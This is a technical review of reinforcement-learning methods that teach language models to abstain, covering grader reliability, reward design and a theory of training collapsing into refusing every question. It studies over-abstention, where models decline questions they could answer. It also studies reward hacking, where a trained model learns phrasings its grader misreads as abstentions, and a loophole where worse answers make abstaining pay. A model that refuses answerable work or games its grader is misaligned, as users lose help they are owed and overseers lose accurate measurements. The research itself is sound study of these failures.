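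An average over all abstentions can make abstaining look warranted even when some of the questions were worth answering. With the "I abstain" line and a threshold of 0.5, one of Moon's models abstained on 97% of the questions, and its forced answers were right only about a third of the time. Moon also asked each model whether its own answers were correct, calibrated these judgements on labelled questions, and accepted only answers with an estimated probability of being correct above 0.5. On average, the 12 models could then answer 46% of the same questions with 71% accuracy. A forced-answer test should therefore report results by confidence level as well as overall.

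The test also changes the prompt, which changes the behaviour under study. Moon's fine-tuned model answered 1% of questions, but at least 93% when the prompt asked for a reply of only a few words. The model could already answer those questions, just as models in the collapse experiments of Che and colleagues refused questions they could still solve. A failed forced-answer test is harder to interpret than a passed one, because a different wording might have brought out the answer.

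### Comparison at equal coverage

After training, Sahoo and Shenk's model answered 35 questions with 65.7% accuracy. The fair comparison is with the starting model's accuracy on its 35 most confident answers, which they do not report. The starting model's risk–coverage curve would give this accuracy at every level of coverage. If the trained model falls on that curve, training has only made it answer fewer questions. If it has a lower risk at the same coverage, it has become better at choosing what to answer.

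Moon made this kind of comparison for the models with the "I abstain" line, which answered 7–9% of the questions. Accuracy was 2.0 to 3.8 percentage points higher when the same number of questions was chosen by the models' own judgement of their answers, but every confidence interval for the difference included zero. The calibrated filter's clear advantage at a threshold of 0.5 therefore came mostly from answering more questions.

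The results of such comparisons depend on how changed answers are handled, because a model's answer can change between the prompt that allows abstention and the prompt that forbids it. Moon found that without the "I abstain" line, models discarded 6.8 more correct answers per 100 abstentions than they would have by following their own judgement. Two other ways of handling the changed answers gave figures of 1.3 and 14.8.

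A risk–coverage curve also doesn't show which point on the curve the model chooses for itself. A model that refuses every question can still have a good curve if its confidence values are useful when it is forced to answer.

### A second grader

All these checks depend on a grader that can distinguish between correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Moon compared three graders with human-checked labels on 240 replies. Two language models matched the labels on 97.1% and 95.4% of replies. The third grader, a fixed rule that checked for an abstention phrase in the first sentence and for the reference answer in the text, matched them on 83.8%.

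The fixed rule did badly because models often abstain without saying so. In replies without the "I abstain" line, the main grader found declared abstentions in 12.7% of cases and undeclared ones in another 7.7%. For three of the four model families, nearly all abstentions were undeclared. For one reasoning model, the main grader counted 20% of replies as abstentions, while the fixed rule counted 1%. Any apparent change in abstention during training could therefore be a change in phrasing.

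Other checks of language-model graders in 2026 were also mostly favourable. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports 96.3% agreement with human labels. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether AI agents refrain from acting when they should, the grader disagreed with the human majority on 4 of 200 replies. In all four, it labelled the reply an abstention when the human majority did not.

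Under an error-penalised reward, the dangerous grading errors are those that classify a wrong answer as an abstention, because each one spares the model a penalty of λ points. At λ = 3, a 2% rate of such errors would add 0.06 points per question, which is more than the 0.036 by which a calibrated filter outscored always abstaining in one of Moon's tests. The agreement rates also come from replies by models that had not been trained against the grader. A model trained against it can learn to produce the phrasings it misclassifies, and the error rate can grow.

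One precaution is to use different graders for training and evaluation. *Abstain-R1* trains with a small, strict grader, which it credits with reducing reward hacking. It then uses a stronger grader to evaluate the model's explanations of why a question can't be answered. The second grader has to check different things, or it may miss the same problems as the first, as the lawyerliness detector did.

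In the mathematics experiment, graders differed widely even without abstentions. The researcher applied three rules to the same 500 replies. Accepting the correct number anywhere in the reply gave an accuracy of 38%, taking the last number gave 27%, and reading only the tagged answer gave 9%. A language model that had agreed with manual labels on 48 of 50 replies estimated the true accuracy at 28%.

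The last-number rule was the most accurate of the three, but it did not clearly make the best reward. After training on it, the model got 16 of 50 test problems right when it always chose the most probable token, compared with 23 before training, though with one run and 50 problems the drop could be chance. When it sampled its replies, as in training, its accuracy rose from 0.265 to 0.325. A second measurement should therefore test the model the way users will run it, as well as the way it ran in training.

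## Training with rewards for abstaining

The most direct way to train on a reliability metric is to use the error-penalised score as the GRPO reward. Wei and colleagues did this with λ = 1 in *TruthRL*, and their models gave far fewer wrong answers. Later methods replace the fixed score for abstaining with one that depends on the question. Their gains over TruthRL are smaller, and some come only from answering fewer questions.

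### TruthRL against a binary reward

Wei and colleagues trained Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, each with up to 50 web pages. They tested the models on CRAG, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps of reasoning. They ran every test both with and without retrieved documents in the prompt. A larger language model judged the answers.

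The main comparison is with a binary reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. Under this reward, a group that contains only abstentions and wrong answers produces no update, whereas the error-penalised score gives the abstentions a higher reward than the wrong answers.

The table gives the results for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG with retrieval. The last column is the truthfulness score, which equals points per hundred questions at λ = 1. The abstention rates can be calculated from the other columns.

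| Method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 5.3 |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% | 15.2 |
| GRPO, binary reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 20.8 |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |

TruthRL more than halved the share of wrong answers and still answered three quarters of the questions, whereas the models of Che and colleagues gradually came to refuse every question under a similar reward. The binary reward produced 3.7 percentage points more correct answers than TruthRL, but also 20.1 points more wrong ones. It is therefore the better choice only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 0.18 times the credit for a correct one.

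TruthRL had the highest truthfulness score in 14 of the 16 combinations of two models, four datasets and two retrieval settings. Most of the improvement came from replacing wrong answers with abstentions. Averaged over the four datasets, accuracy rose only for Llama with retrieval, from 37.7% to 44.4%. It fell slightly in the other three settings, with the largest drop for Qwen without retrieval (22.7% to 18.6%).

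The gain was smaller for larger models. On CRAG with retrieval, the score rose by 31.9 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 10.9 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and 8.5 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The two larger models started from much higher scores (29.1 and 32.1), so they had fewer errors to remove.

### Groups with and without a correct reply

Wei and colleagues found that, during training, the share of abstentions rose steadily in groups made up only of wrong answers and abstentions, but fell in groups with abstentions and at least one correct reply. They conclude that GRPO gives abstaining more or less credit depending on the question, even though the reward for abstaining is always zero.

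This is broadly right, but at λ = 1 an abstention has a positive advantage whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones in its group, even if one of the replies is correct. For example, in a group with one correct reply, three wrong ones and four abstentions, each abstention has an advantage of +0.38. GRPO therefore reinforces abstaining in this group, although Wei and colleagues class the group as one that penalises it.

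Abstention may also have fallen partly because the mix of questions in the second kind of group changed. As the model learns to abstain on questions it rarely gets right, fewer of those questions get a correct reply, so they drop out of this kind of group. The questions that remain are easier, and the model seldom abstained on them to begin with. Tracking a fixed set of questions through training would separate this effect from learning.

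### Evidence that the model knows its limits

Wei and colleagues argue that TruthRL abstains where the model lacks knowledge. They tested this on CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly. TruthRL abstained on 84.5% of these and got the other 15.5% wrong, while the model trained with the binary reward was wrong nearly every time. This is good evidence that TruthRL abstains on hard questions, but it can't show whether TruthRL also abstains on questions it could have answered, because the selection removed those questions.

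The school mathematics benchmark GSM8K is a better test for over-abstention because it is far from the training data and the starting model handled it well. After TruthRL training on CRAG, the model abstained on only 2.7% of GSM8K questions and its accuracy rose from 83.0% to 84.6%, so it had not learned to abstain generally. With R-Tuning, it abstained on 91.3% and its accuracy fell to 2.4%.

A third test used questions that encourage guessing because they name the candidate answers, such as which of two things is larger. The truthfulness score rose from 9.7 to 52.4, but abstention rose only from 10.7% to 14.6%. Most of the gain came from accuracy, which rose from 49.5% to 68.9%. The percentages are consistent with a set of 103 questions, so the difference in abstention would be about four replies.

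None of these tests measures how often the model would have been right on the questions it declined. Wei and colleagues did not run a forced-answer test.

### The cost on MuSiQue

The gap matters most for Qwen2.5-7B on MuSiQue without retrieval, where the model could answer very little.

| Method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy among answered | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 7.9% | 76.7% | 15.4% | 9% | −68.8 |
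| GRPO, binary reward | 13.2% | 84.8% | 2.0% | 13% | −71.7 |
| TruthRL | 3.6% | 5.3% | 91.1% | 40% | −1.7 |
| R-Tuning | 1.4% | 2.1% | 96.5% | 40% | −0.7 |
| Always abstaining | 0% | 0% | 100% | undefined | 0 |

TruthRL raised the score by 67 points but lost more than half of the model's correct answers. R-Tuning scored higher by answering only 3.5% of the questions, and a model that answered none would have scored higher than both. Both methods were right about 40% of the time when they answered, so R-Tuning lost fewer points because it answered fewer questions, not because it was better at choosing which ones to answer.

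At an error penalty of λ = 1, a model that is right 9% of the time when it answers should abstain on most questions. The shift towards abstaining removed 71.4 wrong answers per hundred questions and lost 4.3 correct ones, so it improves the score at any λ above about 0.06. Most of the answers TruthRL still gave were wrong, so by this metric it answered too often.

The model could still have abstained on some questions it should have answered. If the 4.3 lost answers per hundred questions were ones it gave correctly every time, abstaining on them lowered its score by 4.3 points. But they could also have been lucky guesses, spread over 43 questions, each with a 10% chance of success. Answering those 43 questions would lower the score by 34.4 points on average, so abstaining on all of them would be correct.

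Telling these cases apart requires making the model answer each declined question repeatedly. If its success rate was above 50% on a substantial share of those questions, it over-abstained. This test is feasible, since Wei and colleagues already sampled 256 replies to each training question to build the R-Tuning data. It would also help to compare the trained model with the starting model at equal coverage, by scoring the starting model only on the 8.9% of questions on which it was most confident.

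### Other scores for abstaining

Wei and colleagues also trained with abstention scores of −0.5 and +0.5, and concluded that zero gives the best balance. Changing this score is equivalent to changing the error penalty. After the rewards are shifted and rescaled as before, a score of +0.5 corresponds to λ = 3 and −0.5 to λ = 1/3, and group normalisation cancels the change of scale.

The next table scores the three trained models at each of these penalties, in points per hundred questions.

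| Score for abstaining in training | Equivalent λ | Abstained | Points at λ = 1/3 | Points at λ = 1 | Points at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1/3 | 15.4% | 48.7 | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 24.0% | 50.1 | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| +0.5 | 3 | 33.7% | 45.2 | 34.7 | 3.1 |

The model trained with a reward of zero for abstaining did best at λ = 1, the penalty used in its training. At λ = 3, the model trained with a reward of +0.5 did better. The experiment therefore shows only that a trainer should match the reward to the metric, not that zero is the right score for abstaining. At λ = 1/3, matching the reward to the metric gave a result 1.4 points worse, a small difference that could be noise.

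A second variant gave +1 for abstaining on questions that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. It lowered the score on CRAG from 37.2 to 32.7. Wei and colleagues suggest that the labels went out of date as the model learned.

Using a fixed rule instead of a language model to check answers during training did much more damage. The resulting model abstained on 96.4% of CRAG questions and got none of the others right. A likely cause is that a strict rule rejects correct answers that are worded unexpectedly. If a model is right 60% of the time and the rule accepts 70% of its correct answers, the model appears to be right only 42% of the time. That is below the 50% threshold for answering, so abstaining earns a higher reward.

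### TIAR: adding to the advantage

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, adjust the credit for abstaining according to the other replies in the group. Let p be the share of correct replies among those that attempted an answer. At λ = 1, an attempt earns 2p − 1 on average, so abstaining is worth 1 − 2p by comparison. TIAR first computes the ordinary GRPO advantages and then adds

λ′(1 − 2p)

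to the advantage of each abstention. The weight λ′ is separate from the error penalty λ, and Pan and colleagues set it to 1.

If a group of eight replies has four abstentions and four attempts, three of them correct, then p = 0.75. TIAR adds 1 − 2(0.75) = −0.5 to each abstention's advantage, lowering it from −0.38 to −0.88. If a group of twelve has two abstentions and ten attempts, one of them correct, then p = 0.1. TIAR adds 0.8 to each abstention's advantage, raising it from +1.07 to +1.87.

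TIAR adds its term after group normalisation because changing the reward itself would also change the advantages of correct answers. In the earlier group of two correct answers, three wrong ones and three abstentions, p is 0.4, so abstaining would earn +0.2 instead of 0. This would raise the group's mean and lower the advantage of a correct answer from 1.44 to 1.32. TIAR keeps that advantage at 1.44 and raises only the advantage of an abstention, from 0.16 to 0.36. When Pan and colleagues tried changing the reward instead, accuracy fell by 0.76 percentage points.

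Pan and colleagues object that a fixed reward treats all questions as equally difficult. The objection overlooks the group's mean. Under plain GRPO at λ = 1, an abstention's advantage is already

(1 − 2p) × (share of replies that attempt an answer)/(standard deviation).

TIAR thus adds more of a quantity that GRPO already uses, and the answering threshold stays at 50%. The addition matters most when few replies attempt an answer. If seven replies abstain and one answers wrongly, the advantage of abstaining rises from 0.38 to 1.38, based on a single attempted answer.

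The measured effect was small. Pan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on 656 CRAG questions and tested them on AbstentionBench, which includes questions with false premises or missing information. They mainly measured the F1 score for abstaining on questions that have no proper answer. In the abstract, they claim the best F1 in five of six categories. But in the results table, which gives one dataset per category for each model, TIAR is the sole leader in three of twelve cases.

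TIAR had a higher F1 than the fixed reward alone on 17 of 31 datasets, about as many as expected by chance. On one of them, F1 rose from 95.8 to 97.9. The percentages fit a dataset with 23 unanswerable questions, all of which both models declined, so the whole gain would come from one fewer needless abstention.

The results also varied erratically with λ′. A weight of 0.3 was worse than either 0 or 0.5 on most of the datasets in the table, which is hard to explain except as noise between runs, and each setting had only one run. Pan and colleagues give no coverage figures. AbstentionBench mostly tests whether a question has an answer, whereas TIAR's p measures whether the model can find it.

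### CalibraRL: allowing for small samples

One failed attempt is weaker evidence than nine, but TIAR adds a full point to the abstentions in either case. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, use Bayesian statistics to allow for the number of attempts. They begin by treating every success probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then update on the correct and wrong answers in the group. Let q be the resulting probability that the model's true success rate is below 50%. An abstention then earns

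0.5 × (2q − 1).

With one correct answer and nine wrong ones, q is 0.994 and abstaining earns +0.49. With three correct and one wrong, q is 0.1875 and abstaining earns −0.31.

| Attempts in the group | TIAR: added to the advantage | CalibraRL: reward for abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 wrong | +1.00 | +0.25 |
| 1 correct, 9 wrong | +0.80 | +0.49 |
| 3 correct, 1 wrong | −0.50 | −0.31 |
| 1 correct | −1.00 | −0.25 |

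The columns are on different scales because CalibraRL's reward goes through group normalisation and TIAR's addition doesn't. But the two methods also rank the first two rows in opposite order. TIAR gives abstaining more credit after one failure than after nine failures and a success, while CalibraRL gives it less after one failure.

CalibraRL also changes the reward for answers. A correct answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1, minus a penalty of up to 0.5 when the answer's average token probability does not match its correctness.

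The team compared CalibraRL with its own run of TruthRL, giving both the same retrieved passages. It reports accuracy among answered questions and the share of replies that are not wrong. Coverage can be calculated from these two figures.

| Model and test | Coverage, TruthRL | Coverage, CalibraRL | Accuracy among answered, TruthRL | Accuracy among answered, CalibraRL | Points at λ = 1, TruthRL | Points at λ = 1, CalibraRL |
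|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, Natural Questions | 53% | 39% | 63.5% | 68.7% | 14.3 | 14.4 |
| Llama3-8B, TriviaQA | 87% | 76% | 78.4% | 80.3% | 49.4 | 45.9 |
| Llama3-8B, HotpotQA | 47% | 36% | 52.0% | 57.1% | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 57% | 54% | 54.7% | 56.5% | 5.4 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 79% | 79% | 75.6% | 80.4% | 40.4 | 47.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 47% | 45% | 50.5% | 58.7% | 0.5 | 7.8 |

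CalibraRL was more accurate among answered questions in all six rows, which Zhang and colleagues present as their main result. For Llama, much of this advantage came from answering fewer questions. On Natural Questions, TruthRL answered about 14 more questions per hundred and got about 7 more right. If the two models otherwise answered the same questions, the extra answers were right half the time, so at λ = 1 they had no net effect on the score. On TriviaQA, the extra answers were right about two thirds of the time, so by the same reasoning CalibraRL abstained too often and lost 3.5 points.

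The results for Qwen are better. Coverage hardly changed, and the score rose by an average of 5.4 points. The new abstention reward probably did not cause this rise. When Zhang and colleagues set that reward back to zero, the average score fell only from 20.9 to 20.3. When they removed the confidence penalty instead, it fell to 20.2. Removing both gives TruthRL's reward, and the TruthRL model scored 15.4. Either part may be able to produce most of the gain without the other, or the TruthRL run may have gone worse for unrelated reasons. Repeated runs would help distinguish these explanations.

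### AWA-RL: a reward fixed before training

The next method trains a search agent, a model that queries a search engine over several turns before it answers. Declining takes a few words, while finding an answer may take many searches. *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting bias towards declining "lazy refusal" and proposes AWA-RL to counter it.

A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The reward for abstaining starts from p₀, the model's success rate on that question before this training, measured with a version of the model that never abstains. The basic reward is

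1 − p₀^γ,

where γ, the "courage" factor, lies between 0 and 1 and p₀ counts as at least 0.05. With γ = 1, abstaining earns 0.25 on a question with p₀ = 0.75 and 0.9 on one with p₀ = 0.1. With γ = 0.2, the setting that the team prefers, it earns about 0.06 and 0.37.

Lowering γ works much like lowering the error penalty. The average reward for answering is p, so if the success rate hasn't changed since the measurement, answering earns more than abstaining when p exceeds 1 − p^γ. The threshold for answering is 50% when γ = 1 and about 25% when γ = 0.2. A λ of about a third gives the same 25% threshold.

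AWA-RL also adjusts the reward for abstaining according to the abstention rate of the whole batch. It uses the success rates to calculate an expected rate, which is the average of 1 − p₀^γ. If the model abstains more often than expected, the reward falls towards −1, and if it abstains less often, the reward rises towards +1. For example, if the expected rate is 40% and the actual rate is 70%, the actual rate is halfway from 40% to 100%, so the reward moves halfway to −1. On a question where the reward was 0.37, it becomes −0.32. The trainer smooths the adjustment over several steps, so one unusual batch has little effect.

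Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with groups of 16 replies and tested it on HotpotQA, MuSiQue and a similar benchmark. In the runs below, the model had first learned to search by imitating a stronger model. The team devised RA-F1, the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on answered questions.

| Reward for abstaining | Coverage | Accuracy | Accuracy among answered | RA-F1 | Points at λ = 1 |
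|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 98.8% | 55.2% | 55.9% | 55.6 | 11.6 |
| Fixed at 0.4 | 66.2% | 46.9% | 70.8% | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Fixed at 0.6 | 57.9% | 43.8% | 75.0% | 55.0 | 29.7 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 80.8% | 52.9% | 66.2% | 58.5 | 25.0 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.5 | 69.4% | 48.4% | 69.9% | 56.8 | 27.4 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 61.7% | 45.8% | 73.8% | 56.1 | 29.9 |

Zhang and colleagues call γ = 0.2 the "sweet spot", but the best γ depends on the metric. One more answer raises RA-F1 if its chance of being correct is above half of the current RA-F1, here about 29%. A γ of 0.2 sets a similar threshold. At λ = 1 the best setting is γ = 1, which beats the best fixed reward by only 0.2 points, so adjusting the reward by question helps little in these runs.

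The advantage was much larger when training began without the imitation stage. A fixed reward of 0.05 for abstaining produced a model that abstained 99.9% of the time, while AWA-RL with γ = 0.2 answered 75% of the questions and got 59% of those right. The collapse was failed training rather than exploitation of the reward, though Zhang and colleagues call it reward hacking. Abstaining every time earned an average of 0.05, whereas the model trained with no reward for abstaining was right 49% of the time and so earned about 0.49.

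### Labelling the question as answerable or not

Some rewards use a yes-or-no judgement of the question instead of a success rate. *REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) samples 16 replies to each question. If none is correct, each abstention earns +1. If at least one is correct, each abstention earns −1, and wrong answers earn 0 on this part of the reward.

This encourages the model to answer even when it is very unlikely to be right. If a model attempts a question 16 times with a 5% chance of success each time, there is a 56% chance that at least one attempt succeeds. Abstaining on that question is therefore more likely to be penalised than rewarded.

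The method nevertheless did well. REIN also trains the model to write a short judgement of its own reasoning before it answers, and Huang and colleagues tested a version with this step but without abstention. On MATH, that version of Qwen2.5-7B answered every question and got 51.2% right. The full method answered 83.5% of the questions and got 50.9% of all questions right, so it declined about one question in six while giving almost as many correct answers. At λ = 1 it scored 18.3 points, compared with 12.4 for TruthRL at 85.0% coverage. It is unclear how much of this difference comes from the abstention reward, because TruthRL lacks the self-judgement step.

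In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models on questions about who held a role or relationship at a given time. Some of the questions have no answer, and the dataset labels which ones. Abstaining earns 1 on an unanswerable question and 0 otherwise, and a fully correct answer earns 2. On an answerable question that the model can't solve, abstaining earns no more than a wrong answer, so guessing is always the better option.

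A model trained with this reward learns to recognise faulty questions, not gaps in its own knowledge. The reward raised the rate of correct abstention on unanswerable questions by 20% compared with supervised fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning risked making the model overconfident, and that there was a trade-off between accuracy and abstention.

### Answering badly to make abstaining pay

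Tying the reward for abstaining to the success of other replies creates a possible loophole, since worse answers make abstaining more valuable. Take the version that Pan and colleagues rejected, where abstaining earns 1 − 2p. If a share a of the replies abstain, the average reward is

(1 − a)(2p − 1) + a(1 − 2p) = (1 − 2a)(2p − 1).

Once the model abstains in more than half of its replies, the first factor is negative, and the average reward rises as p falls. A model that abstains nine times in ten and gets 80% of its answers right receives an average reward of −0.48. If it got all of those answers wrong, the average would be +0.80.

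GRPO has no direct way to learn this trick. It credits each reply only with its own reward, and a wrong answer has the lowest reward in its group. Wrong answers raise the rewards of the abstentions, so GRPO makes abstentions more likely and wrong answers less likely. The same holds for TIAR and CalibraRL. A trainer would create the incentive if it rewarded each reply for its marginal contribution to the group's total reward, because a wrong answer would then get credit for raising the rewards of the abstentions in its group.

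A milder problem can still arise if a model's answers get worse for some other reason. Its abstentions then receive more reward, so it attempts fewer answers, and training has fewer correct replies to reinforce. A forced-answer test before and after training would detect this, because accuracy on the declined questions would fall.

AWA-RL measures success before training, so answering badly during training cannot raise its basic reward. However, its batch adjustment can push the reward for abstaining below zero when abstentions are too frequent, while a wrong answer still earns zero. In a group of only wrong answers and abstentions, GRPO then reinforces the wrong answers. REIN has a similar flaw whenever one of the 16 replies is correct, unless its other rewards outweigh it. TruthRL has none of these problems, because an abstention always earns 0 and a wrong answer always earns −1.

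### When the whole group abstains

If every reply in a group is an abstention, there are no attempts from which to estimate p. TIAR then adds nothing, and CalibraRL uses its initial assumption, which gives every abstention a reward of zero. REIN gives every abstention +1 because the group contains no correct reply, so a model that refused every question would get a perfect score on this part of the reward.

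The reward values make no difference to training when they are identical across a group, because GRPO then has no learning signal. The model can start answering such a question again only through what it learns from other questions.

AWA-RL's batch adjustment uses that indirect route. When too many replies abstain, it lowers the reward for abstaining on every question, which affects training wherever a group still contains an attempt. If every group consisted entirely of abstentions, even a reward of −1 for abstaining would have no effect. AWA-RL separately rewards citing relevant documents, and this reward can still differ between abstaining replies, but it teaches the model to cite better rather than to answer.

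## How training can drift towards refusing everything

Che and colleagues explain how training can lead a model to abstain in every reply in a group, even on questions it would answer well. Under the error-penalised score, the reward gradient should correct the model and the KL anchor should keep it near its starting point, but both weaken as the model answers less often.

### One factor in both gradients

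Che and colleagues treat the decision to answer as a gate with one adjustable number, v. The model answers with probability

σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v))

and otherwise abstains. It answers half the time at v = 0, 99% of the time at v = 4.6 and 1% of the time at v = −4.6. If its answer has probability q of being correct, the expected gain from answering is

m(q) = (1 + λ)q − λ,

which is positive above the answering threshold and negative below it. The expected score for the question is σ(v) × m(q), and its gradient with respect to v is

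σ′(v) × m(q), where σ′(v) = σ(v) × (1 − σ(v)).

The factor σ′(v) is the probability of answering times the probability of abstaining. It is small whenever the model nearly always makes the same choice, because a small change in v then hardly affects how often it answers. Earlier theory had already found such factors in policy gradients. What Che and colleagues add is that the KL anchor has the same one. If the starting model's gate was at v₀, the gradient of the KL divergence between the two gates is σ′(v) × (v − v₀), so the total push on v is

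σ′(v) × [m(q) − β(v − v₀)].

For example, let λ = 4.5, which gives an answering threshold of 0.82, and let β = 0.01. The starting model answers 88% of the time, and 25% of those answers are right, so m(q) = −3.125.

| Probability of answering | v | Factor σ′(v) | Push from the reward | Pull from the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 1.99 | 0.106 | −0.330 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.250 | −0.781 | +0.0050 |
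| 0.1 | −2.20 | 0.090 | −0.281 | +0.0038 |
| 0.01 | −4.60 | 0.0099 | −0.031 | +0.00065 |
| 0.001 | −6.91 | 0.0010 | −0.0031 | +0.00009 |

As the probability of answering falls from 0.5 to 0.01, the factor shrinks to a twenty-fifth of its size. The anchor's pull drops from 0.0050 to 0.00065, even though the distance from the starting point, which strengthens the pull, more than triples. The anchor would balance the reward only at a v of about −310, where the model answers once in roughly 10^135 attempts.

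Refusing is the right policy for this question. The harm comes when the model is also only 1% likely to answer a question that it would get right 95% of the time. Answering that question gains 0.725 points on average, but the push back towards answering is only 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.725, or about 0.007.

The anchor also imposes only a limited penalty on total refusal. For a model that starts out answering 88% of the time, the KL divergence to a model that never answers is log(1/0.12), or about 2.1. At β = 0.01, the penalty is 0.02 points per question, much less than an overconfident model loses through its errors. Che and colleagues calculate the β at which the penalty would outweigh the loss from errors, and for realistic starting models it is mostly above the range of 0.001 to 0.05 that they consider typical.

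An entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for keeping its choices varied, is no better, because its gradient contains the same factor. Once training has changed how the model writes its answers, the anchor can even favour refusing. It penalises only the replies the model gives, so a model that refuses isn't penalised for the changes in its answers. This effect was tiny in Che and colleagues' simulations.

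### Why separate parameters would prevent the collapse

Suppose that the gate had its own free parameter for every question. Setting the total push to zero gives a resting point of

v = v₀ + m(q)/β.

In the example, this is about +74 for the question the model gets right 95% of the time and −310 for the one it gets right 25% of the time. The model ends up answering the first and refusing the second, as Chow's rule requires. The anchor causes mistakes only for questions very close to the threshold, here those with q between about 0.815 and 0.818. The shrinking factor slows the movement but never reverses it.

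This guarantee covers a single choice between answering and abstaining. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) finds that REINFORCE can lower the probability that a policy gives to the best replies, even with separate parameters and exact gradients. There too, the KL anchor noticeably counters this decline only after the probability has shrunk exponentially.

A real language model uses the same weights for every question. Che and colleagues represent this with a gate of the form

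v = c₀ + c₁ × φ,

where φ is a signal between 0 and 1 that reflects how confident the model is, c₁ sets how strongly the gate depends on the signal, and c₀ is common to all questions.

Suppose the model has a 0.25 probability of being right on each of 80% of the training questions, and a 0.95 probability on each of the other 20%. Answering a question of the first kind loses 3.125 points on average, and answering one of the second kind gains 0.725. If the gate starts at the same v for both, the first kind pushes c₀ down with a weight of 0.8 × 3.125 = 2.5, and the second kind pushes it up with a weight of 0.2 × 0.725 = 0.145. The downward push is about 17 times as strong, so c₀ falls and the model answers both kinds less often.

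The model could stop refusing everything by increasing c₁ until the signal separates the two kinds of question. But the gradient for c₁ also contains σ′(v), so it shrinks as c₀ falls. In the main simulation, while the model was refusing nearly everything, each tenfold increase in training time added only about 1.1 to the size of c₁. Because φ can't exceed 1, the size of c₁ is also the largest gap that the gate can open between any two questions.

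### The three conditions

The collapse therefore needs three things, and within the class of models that Che and colleagues analyse, removing any one of them prevents it.

The first condition is that answering every question loses points on average, meaning the average q is below the answering threshold. In the 80/20 example the average is 0.39 and the threshold 0.82. This condition is necessary for a long collapse but does not guarantee one. In one set of simulations, the model got half the questions right 90% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, so the average q was 0.55 and the condition held for any λ above about 1.2. Yet the models gave some answers almost from the start at values of λ up to 3.5, and went without answering for thousands of time units only when λ was 4 or more.

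The second condition is that the questions share parameters through a bounded readout, such as the signal φ. When Che and colleagues let the signal take any value, the simulated model recovered the best possible policy. A few questions could then have very high signal values, which kept their gates open.

The third condition is that abstaining is a separate action that the model learns to choose. If the model instead always answers and reports a confidence, and the user compares that confidence with a threshold, the model has no abstain action that it could learn to overuse.

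In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) also avoid a learned gate. They train a small network to estimate, at each token, the probability that an unfinished reply will end in a correct answer, and they stop the reply if the estimate falls below a threshold. On a set of olympiad problems that Qwen2.5 solved 43% of the time, this rule let through a tenth of replies, and 91% of those were correct, compared with 75% for the best alternative.

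An anchor to the starting model may do little to discourage abstaining. In their theory, Davidov and colleagues add a special abstention token that the starting model never uses. The KL divergence for that token would be undefined, so they leave it out. Under that definition, the anchor does not penalise abstaining at all.

### A reward curve that looks like progress

In the 80/20 example, suppose that coverage falls equally for both kinds of question. The average reward per question then changes as follows.

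| Policy | Coverage | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 100% | −2.36 |
| On the way down | 50% | −1.18 |
| On the way down | 10% | −0.24 |
| Nearly always refuses | 1% | −0.02 |
| Answers only what it knows | 20% | +0.145 |

The reward rises throughout, because each step removes far more wrong answers than right ones. By the time the model refuses everything, the reward has risen by 94% of the difference between the first policy's reward and the best policy's. A trainer who watches only the reward curve sees fast improvement that levels off, as it usually does in successful training.

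The shape of the curve follows from the shrinking factor. Let p be the probability of answering, small and equal for all questions, and let D be the average loss from answering, here 2.36 points. The average reward is −Dp. The push on c₀ is about −Dp as well, and a change in c₀ changes p by p times as much, so p falls at the rate Dp². Solving this gives

p = 1/(1/p₀ + Dt),

where p₀ is the probability at the start and t is training time. After a while p is about 1/(Dt), and the average reward is about −1/t. By this formula, the fall from 10% to 1% takes about 11 times as long as the fall from 50% to 10%, and the fall from 1% to 0.1% takes ten times as long again.

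Che and colleagues prove a more careful version for their shared gate. The average loss shrinks at most as fast as the formula suggests, up to logarithmic factors, and at least in proportion to 1/t. The time course hardly depends on β once β is small.

In theory, the collapse is temporary. While coverage is low, c₁ keeps growing slowly, so more and more of the model's few answers are to questions it knows. Once those answers earn points on average, the push on the gate reverses. In the main simulation, the average reward became positive at about time 11,500. A model that always takes its more probable choice needed longer, because it answers a question only once its probability of answering passes one half. It started answering again between times 30,000 and 50,000. With either a weaker or a stronger signal, it still gave no answers at time 10 million.

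### Ten steps to silence

Che and colleagues then trained real language models, mainly Qwen2.5-1.5B, on short factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. They built the training mixture to meet the first condition. On 80% of the questions, the model was right between 15% and 35% of the time, and on the other 20% it was right at least 90% of the time. The error penalty was λ = 4.5.

The first token of each reply had to be either an answer symbol or a refusal symbol, and a refusal ended the reply. This let the team read the probability of answering directly from the model instead of estimating it from samples. They used RLOO rather than GRPO because its gradient estimate is unbiased and so could not itself cause a collapse.

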